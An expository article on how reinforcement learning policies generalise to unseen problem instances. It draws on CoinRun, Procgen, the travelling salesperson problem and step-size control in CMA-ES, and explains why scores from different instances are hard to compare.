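# Generalisation of reinforcement learning policies to unseen problem instances, and why results across instances are hard to compare

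## Policies, instances and the basic test

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that rates the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher numbers. Researchers have applied the method to video games, robots, delivery routes and the tuning of other software. In most of these uses, the agent has to handle problems it did not train on. A route planner, for example, has to handle new addresses each day. It therefore matters how much of what the agent learned on one set of problems carries over to others.

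An *instance* is one concrete problem, such as a game level, a set of cities to tour or a function to minimise. Instances come from an *instance distribution*, usually a generator with random settings or a collected library.

### Decision problems and families of them

The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, and an *action* is a move the agent can make. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and a reward function gives the *reward*, a number the agent receives for the step. Another distribution gives the probability of each starting state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next.

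A *policy*, written π, is the learned rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, from what the agent observes. Sometimes the agent observes the whole state. Often it gets only part of it, such as the image on a screen. One attempt at the task from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward over an episode is the *return*:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

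The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 the return is the plain sum of the rewards, and when γ is below 1, later rewards count for less.

An MDP describes a single task, but studying generalisation requires a family of tasks. For example, *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) uses a small grid world in which four rooms connect through doorways. The agent can move forward, turn left or turn right until it reaches a goal. The positions of the doorways, goal and agent vary between episodes, as does the agent's starting direction. The agent trains on 40 such arrangements and is then tested on new ones.

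Such a family is formally called a *contextual MDP*. A context, which may be a random seed, an identification number or a list of parameters, selects one member of the family, the instance, at the start of an episode and stays fixed until the episode ends. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the context can alter the rewards, the transitions, the starting state and what the agent observes. Only the set of actions has to stay the same. The definition doesn't specify whether the agent can see the context or how much the members of a family have in common. Kirk and colleagues point out that it is easy to construct families in which nothing learned on some members helps with the rest.

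Three families recur below. They differ in almost everything that makes scores hard to compare.

### A platform game

CoinRun is a simple game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) built for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right. Touching any of the obstacles in between is fatal. Each level is an instance. A generator builds it from a seed, and the same seed always produces the same level. There are 2³² possible seeds, so the supply of levels is practically endless.

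The state is the full situation in the level, but the policy receives only a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels centred on the character. Two small squares in a corner of the image show the character's speed. The actions are the game's controls. CoinRun later became the first of the 16 games in Procgen, a collection that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Every Procgen game has the same 15 actions and the same image size.

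The agent earns a fixed positive reward for taking the coin and nothing for anything else. An episode ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. The *objective value* measures how good a solution is. Here it is whether the agent solved the level or, over many levels, the percentage solved.

Reward and objective value are nearly identical in this game, but training mildly favours speed, which the percentage of solved levels does not measure. The agents trained with a discount factor of 0.999, and a perfect player needs between 50 and 500 steps, depending on the level. A coin worth 1 therefore contributes about 0.95 to the discounted return if the agent collects it after 50 steps, and about 0.61 after 500.

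### The travelling salesperson problem

The second family is a classic of operations research: given a set of cities, find the shortest closed tour that visits each of them once. An instance is a list of city coordinates. If x₁, …, xₙ are the cities in the order of the visit, the objective value is the length

$$L = \lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert + \lVert x_2 - x_3\rVert + \dots + \lVert x_{n-1} - x_n\rVert + \lVert x_n - x_1\rVert .$$

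A policy can build the tour one city at a time. In *NeuFACO* (2025), a system in which a neural network guides a search modelled on ant colonies, the state is the instance, the set of cities already visited and the current city. The action is to choose the next unvisited city. *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018) also gives its network the first city, because the tour has to end there. The order of the cities in between no longer matters once the agent has visited them.

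Reinforcement learning maximises reward, but a good tour is short, so the reward can be the negative of the tour length. Bello, Pham and colleagues (2016) used this reward in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, and *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (2026) uses it with a more recent training method. The same kind of network can also learn from examples of optimal tours, without a reward, so a "neural solver" does not necessarily use reinforcement learning.

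*NeuFACO* gives the reward once, when the tour is complete, while *Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization via Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a reward for each leg, equal to the negative distance to the next city. Without discounting, the return is the same. For four cities at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the tour around the edge has length 4, and the return is −4 either way.

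With γ set to 0.9, the return becomes −3.44 when the reward is given leg by leg and −2.92 when it is all given on the last leg. The worse tour, which uses both diagonals and two sides, has length 4.83. Its leg-by-leg return is −4.19 if the agent starts along a diagonal and −4.11 if it starts along a side, although the loop is the same. Discounting does not change the objective value, which is the tour's length. The return is a training signal, so a tour's quality should be judged by its length.

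Even tour lengths can't be compared directly across instances of different sizes. Kool and colleagues report that the optimal tour averages 3.84 for random instances with 20 cities, 5.70 with 50 and 7.76 with 100. An average length of 6 would therefore be about 56% too long for 20 cities, about 5% too long for 50 and impossible for 100.

### Settings that change while an algorithm runs

In the third family, the policy adjusts another algorithm, which solves the problem. Most search algorithms have settings that users usually fix before the run. *Dynamic algorithm configuration*, which Adriaensen, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2022) survey in *Automated Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, lets a learned policy change them during the run.

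Their first case study concerns CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy), a widely used method for minimising a function when only its values at chosen points are available. In every round, or generation, CMA-ES draws a batch of candidate points from a bell-shaped distribution, evaluates them and shifts the distribution towards the better ones. The *step size* sets how widely the candidates spread. A large step size lets the search cross poor regions quickly, while a small one lets it refine a good region. A hand-designed rule called CSA (Cumulative Step Length Adaptation) sets the step size by default.

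Shala, Biedenkapp and colleagues, in *Learning Step-Size Adaptation in CMA-ES*, replaced that rule with a policy. An instance consists of a function to minimise, a starting point and a starting step size. The policy observes the current step size, a summary of the recent path of the search, and the last 40 step sizes and changes in function value. Its action is the next step size, which can be any positive number. The reward after each generation is the negative of the lowest function value found so far. They trained the policy with guided policy search, a reinforcement learning method in which the agent first imitates a teacher, here CSA, and then tries to improve on it.

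The objective value is the lowest function value at the end of the run, but here the reward can rank runs differently. Suppose two runs each last 50 generations. Run A has a best value of 100 for the first ten generations and 1 for the remaining forty, so its return is −1,040. Run B stays at 100 for 49 generations and reaches 0 in the last, so its return is −4,900. Run B found the better solution but has a much worse return. Shala and colleagues chose this reward because a user may not know in advance how long the search can run and will want good values early.

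They then report a third quantity, the probability that a run with the learned policy ends with a lower value than a run with CSA. They estimate it by comparing each of 25 runs with the learned policy against each of 25 runs with CSA. This measure is more practical than raw function values because the test functions have very different scales. Their plots for Rastrigin span roughly −100 to 300, while those for Schwefel go up to 10,000.

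The contextual MDP fits this family well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) formulates it so that instances share their states and actions but differ in rewards and transitions. The same increase in step size may speed up the search on one function and overshoot the minimum on another. In *Reinforcement Learning to Choose Optimizers*, Van der Schelling, Toshniwal and Bessa (2026) use a policy that decides which of several optimisers runs next and for how long. They point out that oscillating function values are normal on a noisy problem, but on a smooth, bowl-shaped one they mean that the search is diverging and needs a change. A policy without information about the context has to treat the two cases alike, so theirs also receives a rough description of the problem, including its number of dimensions and its noise level.

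### Train, freeze, test

In the basic experiment, researchers train a policy on one set of instances, freeze it, and measure its performance on a different set. The test is *zero-shot* because the policy gets no further training on the new instances.

Write G(π, c) for the expected return of policy π on the instance with context c. Training on N instances then aims to maximise the average

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G(\pi, c_i),$$

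whereas the real target is the expectation over the whole instance distribution D:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\, G(\pi, c).$$

Nobody can compute the second quantity for four billion game levels, let alone for all sets of 50 cities. The training average serves as an estimate, but it is biased for the finished policy because the policy was trained on the same instances. Testing the policy on fresh instances from D removes that bias, which is the only reason for a separate test set.

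Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and scored each over 10,000 episodes. With 100 training levels and a small network, the agents solved 99% of the training levels and 67% of new ones. The standard error of such a percentage over 10,000 episodes is about half a point, so chance in the choice of test levels cannot explain the gap. When every training episode drew its level from the full range of seeds, the agents solved 91% of training levels and 90% of new ones. Kool and colleagues use only this second approach, generating about 128 million instances during training for each problem size and testing on 10,000 more.

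A test set need not come from the training distribution. Adriaensen and colleagues, who repeated the CMA-ES experiment, trained on ten functions with ten starting conditions each and tested on twelve other functions. Each of their five trained policies did significantly better than CSA, in the statistical sense, on 8 to 10 of the twelve and significantly worse on up to three. The policies did transfer to new functions, but the twelve were picked by hand, not sampled at random, so their average result is a doubtful estimate of J for any wider distribution.

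A zero-shot test rules out training on the test instances but does not limit computing time. On 100-city instances of the travelling salesperson problem, where the optimal tours averaged 7.77, the frozen policy of Bello and colleagues produced tours of average length 8.30 when it always took its most probable next city. When they sampled 1.28 million tours per instance from a frozen policy and kept the shortest, the average fell to 7.88. Both results are zero-shot. A third variant, which they call active search, reached 7.83, but it continues training the policy on the test instance itself, so its result no longer measures what the policy had learned beforehand.

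For a long time, researchers mostly did not test policies on new instances. The field's best-known benchmarks, a collection of Atari video games and a set of simulated bodies in the physics engine MuJoCo, score a policy in the same environment where it trained. Such a score can show that an algorithm learns, but not whether the policy has acquired a skill or memorised a sequence of moves. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on the Procgen games with the levels always in the same order, roughly as an Atari game presents them. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels but learned almost nothing that helped them on randomly chosen levels. The result leaves open whether Atari agents memorise, but their scores would look much the same if they did.

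Given a proper test set, two questions remain. The first is whether the policy transfers, meaning it still performs well on unseen instances. The second is whether its results on different instances can be compared when one is a solved level, another a tour of length 5.8 and a third a function value of 300.

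## What counts as an unseen instance

Researchers call an instance unseen if the policy did not train on it, so the term covers very different tests. A policy trained on tours of 20 to 50 cities may be tested on a new set of 40 cities, a set of 200, or the stops of a real delivery round. A good result on the new set of 40 is weak evidence of how the policy will perform on the other two.

### Five kinds of new instance

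Suppose a policy for the travelling salesperson problem is trained on generated instances. The generator either scatters 20, 30, 40 or 50 cities evenly over a square, or packs exactly 20 into a few tight clusters. At least five tests could then be called "unseen".

| Test | Example | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| New seed | 40 scattered cities in new positions | Only the random details |
| Interpolation | 35 scattered cities | A number between those in training |
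| Extrapolation | 200 scattered cities | A number beyond the trained range |
| New combination | 50 cities in clusters | The pairing of a familiar size with a familiar layout |
| Another source | The stops of a real delivery round | The process that produces the instances |

Only the new-seed test draws from the distribution the policy trained on. Tours of 35 cities never occur in this training set, so even interpolation involves a small distribution shift. If the generator had picked any number of cities from 20 to 50, a tour of 35 would count as a new seed. The distinction between new seeds and interpolation is also less clear for continuous quantities such as the length of a robot's arm. Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, use 20 contexts for training, 20 to test interpolation and 20 to test extrapolation,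 and no context appears in more than one set.

When instances differ in two quantities, one value can be familiar from training and the other new. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) includes experiments on a simulated walker whose gravity and motor strength both change. In addition to interpolation and extrapolation, it uses a mixed test, in which one quantity lies outside the trained range and the other inside it. A new combination is a different case, in which both values appeared in training but never together.

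Kirk and colleagues illustrate new combinations with a simulator whose training set varies friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, or gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. They count friction 0.5 with gravity 0.5 as a new combination, and friction 0.2 as extrapolation. But they also describe new combinations as points inside the convex hull of the training set, the smallest region without dents that contains it. These descriptions conflict because the hull is a triangle in which friction and gravity always add up to at least 1.5, so 0.5 with 0.5 lies outside it. Researchers who report "interpolation" over several factors need to state which rule they used.

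Kirk and colleagues also rank the tests by difficulty. Interpolation along an ordered factor, such as the number of cities, is easiest. New combinations that involve an unordered factor, such as the type of layout, are harder, extrapolation along an ordered factor is harder still, and extrapolation along an unordered factor is hardest. Layout types have no order, so training on scattered and clustered cities gives a policy little information about how to handle cities in a ring. They see no reason to expect a standard method to act correctly on values absent from its training, unless it has prior knowledge or can adapt. The ranking is a reasoned expectation, and particular cases can differ from it. Going from 50 cities to 51 is formally extrapolation, but it is probably easier than many new combinations.

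### What a seed leaves open

A seed identifies a level but does not describe it, so level 1,042 of a game does not meaningfully lie between levels 1,041 and 1,043. A generator that accepts only a seed therefore cannot support most of the tests in the table. The researcher can choose only how many seeds to train on. Under the standard Procgen protocol, researchers train a policy on 200 levels of a game and test it on the full range of seeds. On other benchmarks, they hold back a few seeds for testing and train on the rest. Kirk and colleagues consider this second approach a weak test because it detects little beyond memorisation. They still want it as the minimum for all of reinforcement learning, because researchers used to test on the training environment itself.

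They criticise seed-based tests for making a policy's weaknesses hard to diagnose. With enough levels, such a test estimates the average return over the generator's output to any desired accuracy. If the average is low, however, the test doesn't show whether the policy fails on long levels, crowded ones or unfamiliar backgrounds, so a researcher cannot isolate one of these weaknesses to fix it. Of the 55 environments in their survey, 21 generate at least some of their content from seeds.

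In *C-Procgen*, Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) show how much users may be unable to tell about a level from its seed. They rewrote the code of the Procgen games to expose more than 200 parameters, including the agent's speed, the map size and the reward for finishing. In the original Leaper, one of the games, users could not set the number of lanes. They could only choose between "easy" and "hard" modes, and some easy levels were harder than some hard ones.

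Kirk and colleagues propose a compromise in which the researcher sets the factors of interest and the generator fills in the rest. In Obstacle Tower, a 3D game, a generator lays out the levels while the researcher controls their visual appearance. MiniHack, a toolkit for building grid-based dungeon games, lets researchers specify as much of a level as they like in a description language and randomise the rest. For tours, the researcher would fix the numbers of cities and clusters, and the seed would determine only where the cities are. The researcher would then report a score for each setting rather than one average.

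This control lets researchers choose different parameter settings, which Tan and colleagues acknowledge makes studies harder to compare. They did not supply a standard test protocol with their games. A fixed list of seeds is a crude test, but it lets all researchers run the same test.

### One best policy for every instance

Some instances differ in ways that no policy could handle using only its observations. To exclude these from benchmarks, Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose that a single policy should exist that is optimal on every training and test instance, though it may be hard to learn.

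Many benchmarks satisfy the rule. New background textures in CoinRun do not change the best move. A simulated robot that starts from a different position each time also fits, because a policy that is optimal from every position is optimal wherever the robot starts. The rule breaks when something hidden changes the best action. For example, a robot that observes only the positions and speeds of its joints cannot observe gravity or friction. A policy that uses only the current observation must then respond to the same observation identically in low and high gravity, although the two require different movements.

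In a small example, an agent faces two identical doors with a prize behind one of them. The prize is behind the left door in half of the instances and behind the right door in the other half. The agent loses one point each time it picks the wrong door, and the episode ends when it finds the prize or has used ten tries. The agent's observation never changes.

| Policy | Return, prize on left | Return, prize on right | Average |
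|---|---|---|---|
| Always open the left door | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Toss a coin at every try | about −1 | about −1 | about −1 |
| Try left, then right (needs memory) | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Know where the prize is | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without memory or extra information, no policy does better on average than tossing a coin. A policy that tosses a coin scores about −1 on both training and test instances. It falls short of a perfect 0 because it lacks information, not because it fails to generalise, so more training instances would not help.

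Now suppose the prize happened to be on the left in every training instance. The agent learns to open the left door, scores 0 in training and averages −5 on the full distribution. Four of the five lost points come from the one-sided training set, because an agent choosing doors by coin toss would have lost only one. The remaining point comes from what the agent cannot observe. Someone who compared only the training and test scores would attribute all five points to poor generalisation.

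Irpan and Song object to benchmarks with hidden differences between instances, mainly on theoretical grounds. The policy with the best average over the instances may not be the best on any single one, which undermines analyses that assume one policy is optimal on all of them. They accept that a good average may be enough for someone who wants a robust policy. Hidden differences are also common in practice; a delivery driver, for example, does not know every road closure in advance. Benchmarks that include them can therefore still be useful, provided that researchers judge a policy against the best score possible with the same information.

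### Can a policy work out which instance it faces?

Irpan and Song describe two ways to handle a hidden parameter. The policy can receive the parameter as input, or it can receive the history of observations and actions, from which it can infer the parameter. Kirk and colleagues' definition of zero-shot testing permits the use of history, as long as the policy adapts within one episode and carries nothing over to the next.

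In the door example, memory halves the expected loss, from 1 to 0.5, but it does not satisfy the strict form of the principle, because the agent has to open its first door before it has any evidence. To be optimal on both kinds of instance, the agent would have to observe the hidden parameter. Memory comes close to this when the agent can infer the parameter quickly and with little loss, as when a robot can detect gravity from one small movement. It helps little when the first mistake ends the episode.

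Benad and colleagues built a benchmark around a similar conflict. In some of their simulated tasks, the same motor command pushes in opposite directions in different instances. They call a family *non-overlapping* if every policy that relies on the current state alone falls clearly short somewhere. With returns rescaled by fixed bounds for each environment, the condition is

$$\max_{c}\left[\bar{J}_c(\pi_c^*) - \bar{J}_c(\pi)\right] \ge \varepsilon$$

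for some fixed ε above zero and every such policy π. Here π*_c is the best policy for context c, and the bar marks the rescaled return. In an *overlapping* family, one policy can come as close as desired to the best return on every instance.

A policy without memory, trained across varied contexts, scored 0.71 on the overlapping families and 0.41 on the others. A recurrent policy, which carries information from step to step, scored 0.73 on both. The recurrent network was much larger and learned with a different algorithm, so memory may not explain the whole difference. A third policy allows a cleaner comparison because it used the same algorithm as the memoryless one but received the context as input. It scored 0.71 on the overlapping families and 0.74 on the others, which suggests that missing information was the main cause of the 0.41. These scores pool the training, interpolation and extrapolation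 contexts, so they do not measure a drop from training to test.

Memory can also help where nothing is hidden. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. The robot can read a map that shows exactly where they are, or peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time. After enough practice on the training zoos, it reads all their maps perfectly, so map reading is the best policy in training. In a new zoo, peeking is better if the robot misreads the map more than 5% of the time.

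The zoo satisfies the principle of unchanged optimality, since reading the map perfectly would be the best policy in every zoo. The robot did not learn to read all maps from the limited set it was given, which is a true failure to generalise. Ghosh and colleagues describe the new zoo as partially hidden from the robot, even though the map contains all the information it needs.

They tested the idea with an image-labelling game in which the agent keeps guessing until it is right and loses a point for each error. An agent trained with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, kept repeating the same wrong label on new images. A variant that worked through the labels by process of elimination did better on new images, although both performed equally well in training. A policy can thus do well on unseen instances partly by recovering from its mistakes.

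### When the designers have seen the test

An instance can be new to the policy but familiar to the people who designed it. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) gave the name *evaluation overfitting* to cases where an algorithm scores well in an evaluation but poorly across the conditions the evaluation is meant to represent. Its extreme example is Mountain Car, a classic exercise whose solution is well known. A designer could submit that solution as an "algorithm" and beat every competitor that has to learn. More often the bias is unintentional. Researchers try learning rates and input formats on a simulator until one works, then report the score from the same simulator.

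Whiteson and colleagues distinguish fitting an algorithm to its target distribution, which is always desirable, from fitting it to the evaluation in ways that reduce its performance on that distribution. For example, a solver that handles only 50-city tours is well fitted if its users only ever have 50 cities, but overfitted if they have anywhere from 20 to 500 and the evaluation happened to use 50.

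*Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* recommends using parameterised problem generators to evaluate algorithms on many environments drawn from a distribution. In the "open" version of this evaluation, designers know the generator and may practise on it, but the test uses new environments drawn from it. In the "secret" version, designers receive only a fixed set of practice environments, while a neutral party keeps the generator. Secrecy helps when the generator only approximates real conditions, such as the winds a helicopter will meet, because designers cannot exploit its peculiarities. It is practical for competitions, but hardly for comparing algorithms over many years.

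To try the open version, they randomised three classic control problems, including the range of the agent's observations. They compared a method that learns this range as it runs with one that uses a fixed, very wide range and one that is given the correct range in advance. For each method, they tried 3,024 configurations on 25 environments and ran the best one on 100 new environments. The self-adjusting method clearly beat the one with the fixed range and roughly matched the one given the correct range. They acknowledge that they chose the distribution to favour self-adjustment, but a single environment would not have shown the advantage, because the designer could have looked up the range. The agents kept learning during the test, so the experiment measured how well a learning algorithm generalises rather than how well a frozen policy does.

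The separate set of 25 environments guards against the bias from picking the best-scoring checkpoint, which affects frozen policies just as much. Suppose a researcher saves 20 checkpoints, or snapshots of a policy during training, and each would solve 60% of all instances. On 100 test instances, chance moves a score by about 5 percentage points. If the 20 scores were independent, the best would average about 69%, and reporting it would overstate the policy's success rate by 9 points. Scores on the same 100 instances tend to rise and fall together, which shrinks the bias but does not remove it. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of instances and reporting its score on another removes the bias.

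The problem persists in current work such as OpenVLA-OFT, a model that learned from demonstrations to turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Its developers chose among checkpoints saved every 50,000 training steps. Gao, Gautam and colleagues note in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, that this weakens any claim to an independent test.

### Pretraining and the unseen cup

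Many robot policies now start from models pretrained on huge collections of images, text and video. A cup that is absent from the robot's own training data may closely resemble thousands of cups in the pretraining data. Whether the cup counts as unseen therefore depends on all of the policy's training, of which reinforcement learning may be only the last stage.

Gao and colleagues recommend that researchers state which factor they claim is new, such as the object, the scene, the instruction or the robot's body, and withhold that factor from training. Randomly splitting recorded episodes does not ensure this, because the same kitchen and the same cup can appear in both the training and test sets. They cite two benchmarks that withhold factors. CALVIN trains policies in three environments and tests them in a fourth with different textures and object positions. VIMA-Bench has four test levels: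 new placements of objects, new combinations, new objects and textures, and new tasks. It holds back 4 of its 17 tasks for the last level.

For pretrained models, they ask researchers to report how far the training data cover each factor and to describe the pretraining sources by category. A category such as "web images" indicates that the training data probably included cups, but not whether they included the particular cup used in the test. A claim that an instance is unseen is therefore weaker for such a model than for a policy trained from scratch on a known list of levels.

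As part of the protocol, researchers should also declare whether the policy may use demonstrations, explore, update its memory or change its parameters during the test. They should report results with and without adaptation separately. If a system looks up similar past examples and adjusts itself to them before acting, those examples count towards its test-time budget.

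## Why a trained policy fails on new instances

A high training score does not show whether a policy has learned a general skill or only what to do on its training instances. Researchers have measured how many training instances a policy needs before it scores as well on new instances as on the training ones. Two detailed theories address why policies trained on fewer instances fail. One concerns what the agent does not know about a new instance, and the other the behaviour that repeated training on the same instances rewards.

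### How many levels it takes

The best-known measurements date from the late 2010s. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of CoinRun levels in eight sizes, from 100 to 16,000 levels, and trained another agent on a new level in every episode. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. They ran the experiment five times, with new training sets each time. The agent that got a new level every episode saw about 2 million levels. Over the same number of episodes, an agent with 100 levels would play each one about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels about 125 times.

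The experiments used two networks to process the image, a small one and a deeper one called IMPALA-CNN. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
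| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Cobbe and colleagues report that the small network overfits substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and somewhat at 16,000. At 4,000 levels, it did 12 percentage points worse on new levels than on its training levels, while IMPALA-CNN did only 2 points worse. The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those mazes and 87% of new ones. The gap disappeared only with 128,000 training mazes.

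Cobbe and colleagues extended the test to 16 games with Procgen, training agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on unseen ones.

In the experiment with a fixed order of levels, described earlier, the agent went back to the first level whenever it failed and rarely got past the twentieth. It therefore practised almost entirely on the same few levels, which may be why so little of what it learned carried over to other levels.

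### Why more levels can raise the training score

A larger training set is harder to memorise, and the small network's training scores on CoinRun mostly fall as the set grows. In many games, however, the training score starts to rise again beyond a certain size. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant with several coins scattered over each level, agents averaged 14.0 points on their training levels with 100 levels, 10.4 with 1,600 and 16.0 with an unlimited supply. On new levels they averaged 2.2, 8.9 and 15.9, respectively.

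Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. Generated levels vary in difficulty, and an agent gets no reward on a hard level until it can get past the obstacles, which it can learn to do on easier levels. In a small set, the agent can master the easy levels by memorising them, which does not help with the hard ones. In a large set, memorising helps less and general skills help more, including on the other training levels. Supervised learning lacks this effect because the program is given the correct answers from the start, even for hard examples. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly, for instance by removing the easy levels.

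### Recent measurements

In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) ran a similar experiment in a version of Super Mario Bros. They trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm from the CoinRun study, and tested them on 1,000 levels outside the training sets. All agents earned rewards for making progress and finishing. "Runners" earned nothing else, "collectors" earned extra for coins and power-ups, and "killers" for defeating enemies. The table shows the percentage of test levels won.

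| Training levels | Runner | Collector | Killer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 20.2 | 22.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 53.5 | 54.0 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 75.1 | 82.3 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 85.5 | 68.0 |

These percentages come from a generous rule that counts a level as won if any of ten attempts succeeds. Under this rule, an agent with a 10% chance on every level would win about 65% of levels, as would an agent that always wins 65% of the levels and never wins the rest. The runner's true success rate per attempt could therefore be anywhere between 10% and 65%. Arimura and colleagues also restricted the test levels, but not the training levels, to those with more than ten coins and more than ten enemies. They report results only for test levels, which show how performance on new levels grows but not how far it lags behind performance on training levels.

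The killer's drop at 50,000 levels is the most surprising result. All agents trained for the same number of steps, so those with a larger set visited each level fewer times. Arimura and colleagues suggest that fighting enemies is riskier and takes more practice per level to learn, though they did not test this.

The number of levels may not be the only thing that affects generalisation. *Certifying cooperation* (2026), a paper on generating tasks for teams of agents, cites the CoinRun and Procgen figures as evidence that generalisation depends on the number of distinct instances rather than the amount of practice. Those experiments show that more levels help when practice is held constant, but they do not show that the amount of practice is unimportant.

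Extra training on a small set of levels can fail to improve a policy's performance on new ones. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games. In one of them, Heist, an agent scores 10 points for finishing a level and nothing otherwise.

| Heist, average return | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.54 | 3.15 |
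| After 8 million steps | 4.42 | 2.88 |
| After 25 million steps | 6.94 | 3.00 |

After the longer training, the agents finished 69% of their training levels but only 30% of new ones, about the same as random play. Their score on the training levels had improved greatly from the shorter runs, while their score on new levels had barely changed. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the length of training was not the only difference.

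### Acting on a guess as if it were knowledge

Ghosh and colleagues, whose robot zookeeper appeared earlier, attribute such failures to the agent's uncertainty. After an agent has trained on 200 mazes, many ideas about how mazes work would fit all 200 but lead to different predictions about the next one. As with the zookeeper's map, part of the problem is hidden from the agent, even if it can see the whole maze.

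A decision problem with a hidden part is called a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call theirs an *epistemic POMDP*, because what is missing is knowledge and not part of the observation. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to every environment M that might be the true one. The training data D make some of these environments more likely and rule out others, which gives an updated distribution P(M | D). In the epistemic POMDP, each episode draws one environment from this distribution and keeps it until the end, without revealing which one it is. The value of a policy π is its average return over the draws:

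$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right].$$

Each M is a complete set of rules covering every possible level. If the prior is correct, this value equals the policy's expected return at test time. Standard reinforcement learning instead maximises the return in an environment made up only of the training levels.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) applies the epistemic POMDP to agents that learn from a fixed record of past behaviour. It contrasts this with meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent prepares for a range of real tasks. An epistemic POMDP has only one true environment, but the agent is uncertain which of many possible environments it is.

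The image-labelling game of Ghosh and colleagues, described earlier, shows how this uncertainty affects a policy. The agent guesses which of ten labels fits a picture of a garment and loses a point for each wrong guess. It trained on 10,000 pictures, with at most 20 guesses for each.

Once the agent has learned the training pictures, its first guess is always right, so its score doesn't depend on what it would do after a mistake. Its policy depends only on the picture, which doesn't change after a wrong guess. If its first guess on a new picture is wrong, it therefore repeats that guess until the limit of 20 stops it.

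Suppose that, given the training data, a new picture has an 80% chance of showing a shirt and a 20% chance of showing a coat. The table compares four policies by their expected number of wrong guesses.

| Policy | If it is a shirt | If it is a coat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "shirt" | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Either label with equal chance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Shirt" two times in three, at random | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
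| "Shirt", then "coat" | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

Always answering "shirt" would be best if only the first guess counted, but with repeated guesses it is the worst of the four policies. The best policy tries the labels from most to least likely, which requires memory. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy without memory picks each label with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Here the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2 are in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives the policy in the third row.

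Before it started, the agent was given a record of every possible guess on every training picture, so it knew the penalty for each wrong guess. Its failure on new pictures therefore did not come from trying too few options in training.

A policy can be the best choice in nearly every environment the agent considers possible and still be a poor choice overall. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step with 99% probability but loses 200 points per step with 1% probability, and the agent cannot find out which is the case. The action is very probably the right one, but it loses 1.01 points per step on average. An agent that takes it only half the time loses half as much on average, and one that never takes it loses nothing.

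Adding randomness during training can help a policy generalise. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues found that results on new levels improved when they replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or rewarded it for keeping its behaviour varied. Either change helped more than any of the techniques they borrowed from supervised learning.

But the right amount of randomness depends on what the agent knows. Consider a maze with ten forks in a row, where the exit is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. If the agent reaches any other end, it goes back to the start. A good policy without memory picks a side at random at the first fork and keeps turning that way, so it finds the exit on half of its attempts. If it takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each later fork, its success rate falls to 19%. An agent that turns at random at every fork succeeds once in 1,024 attempts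 on average.

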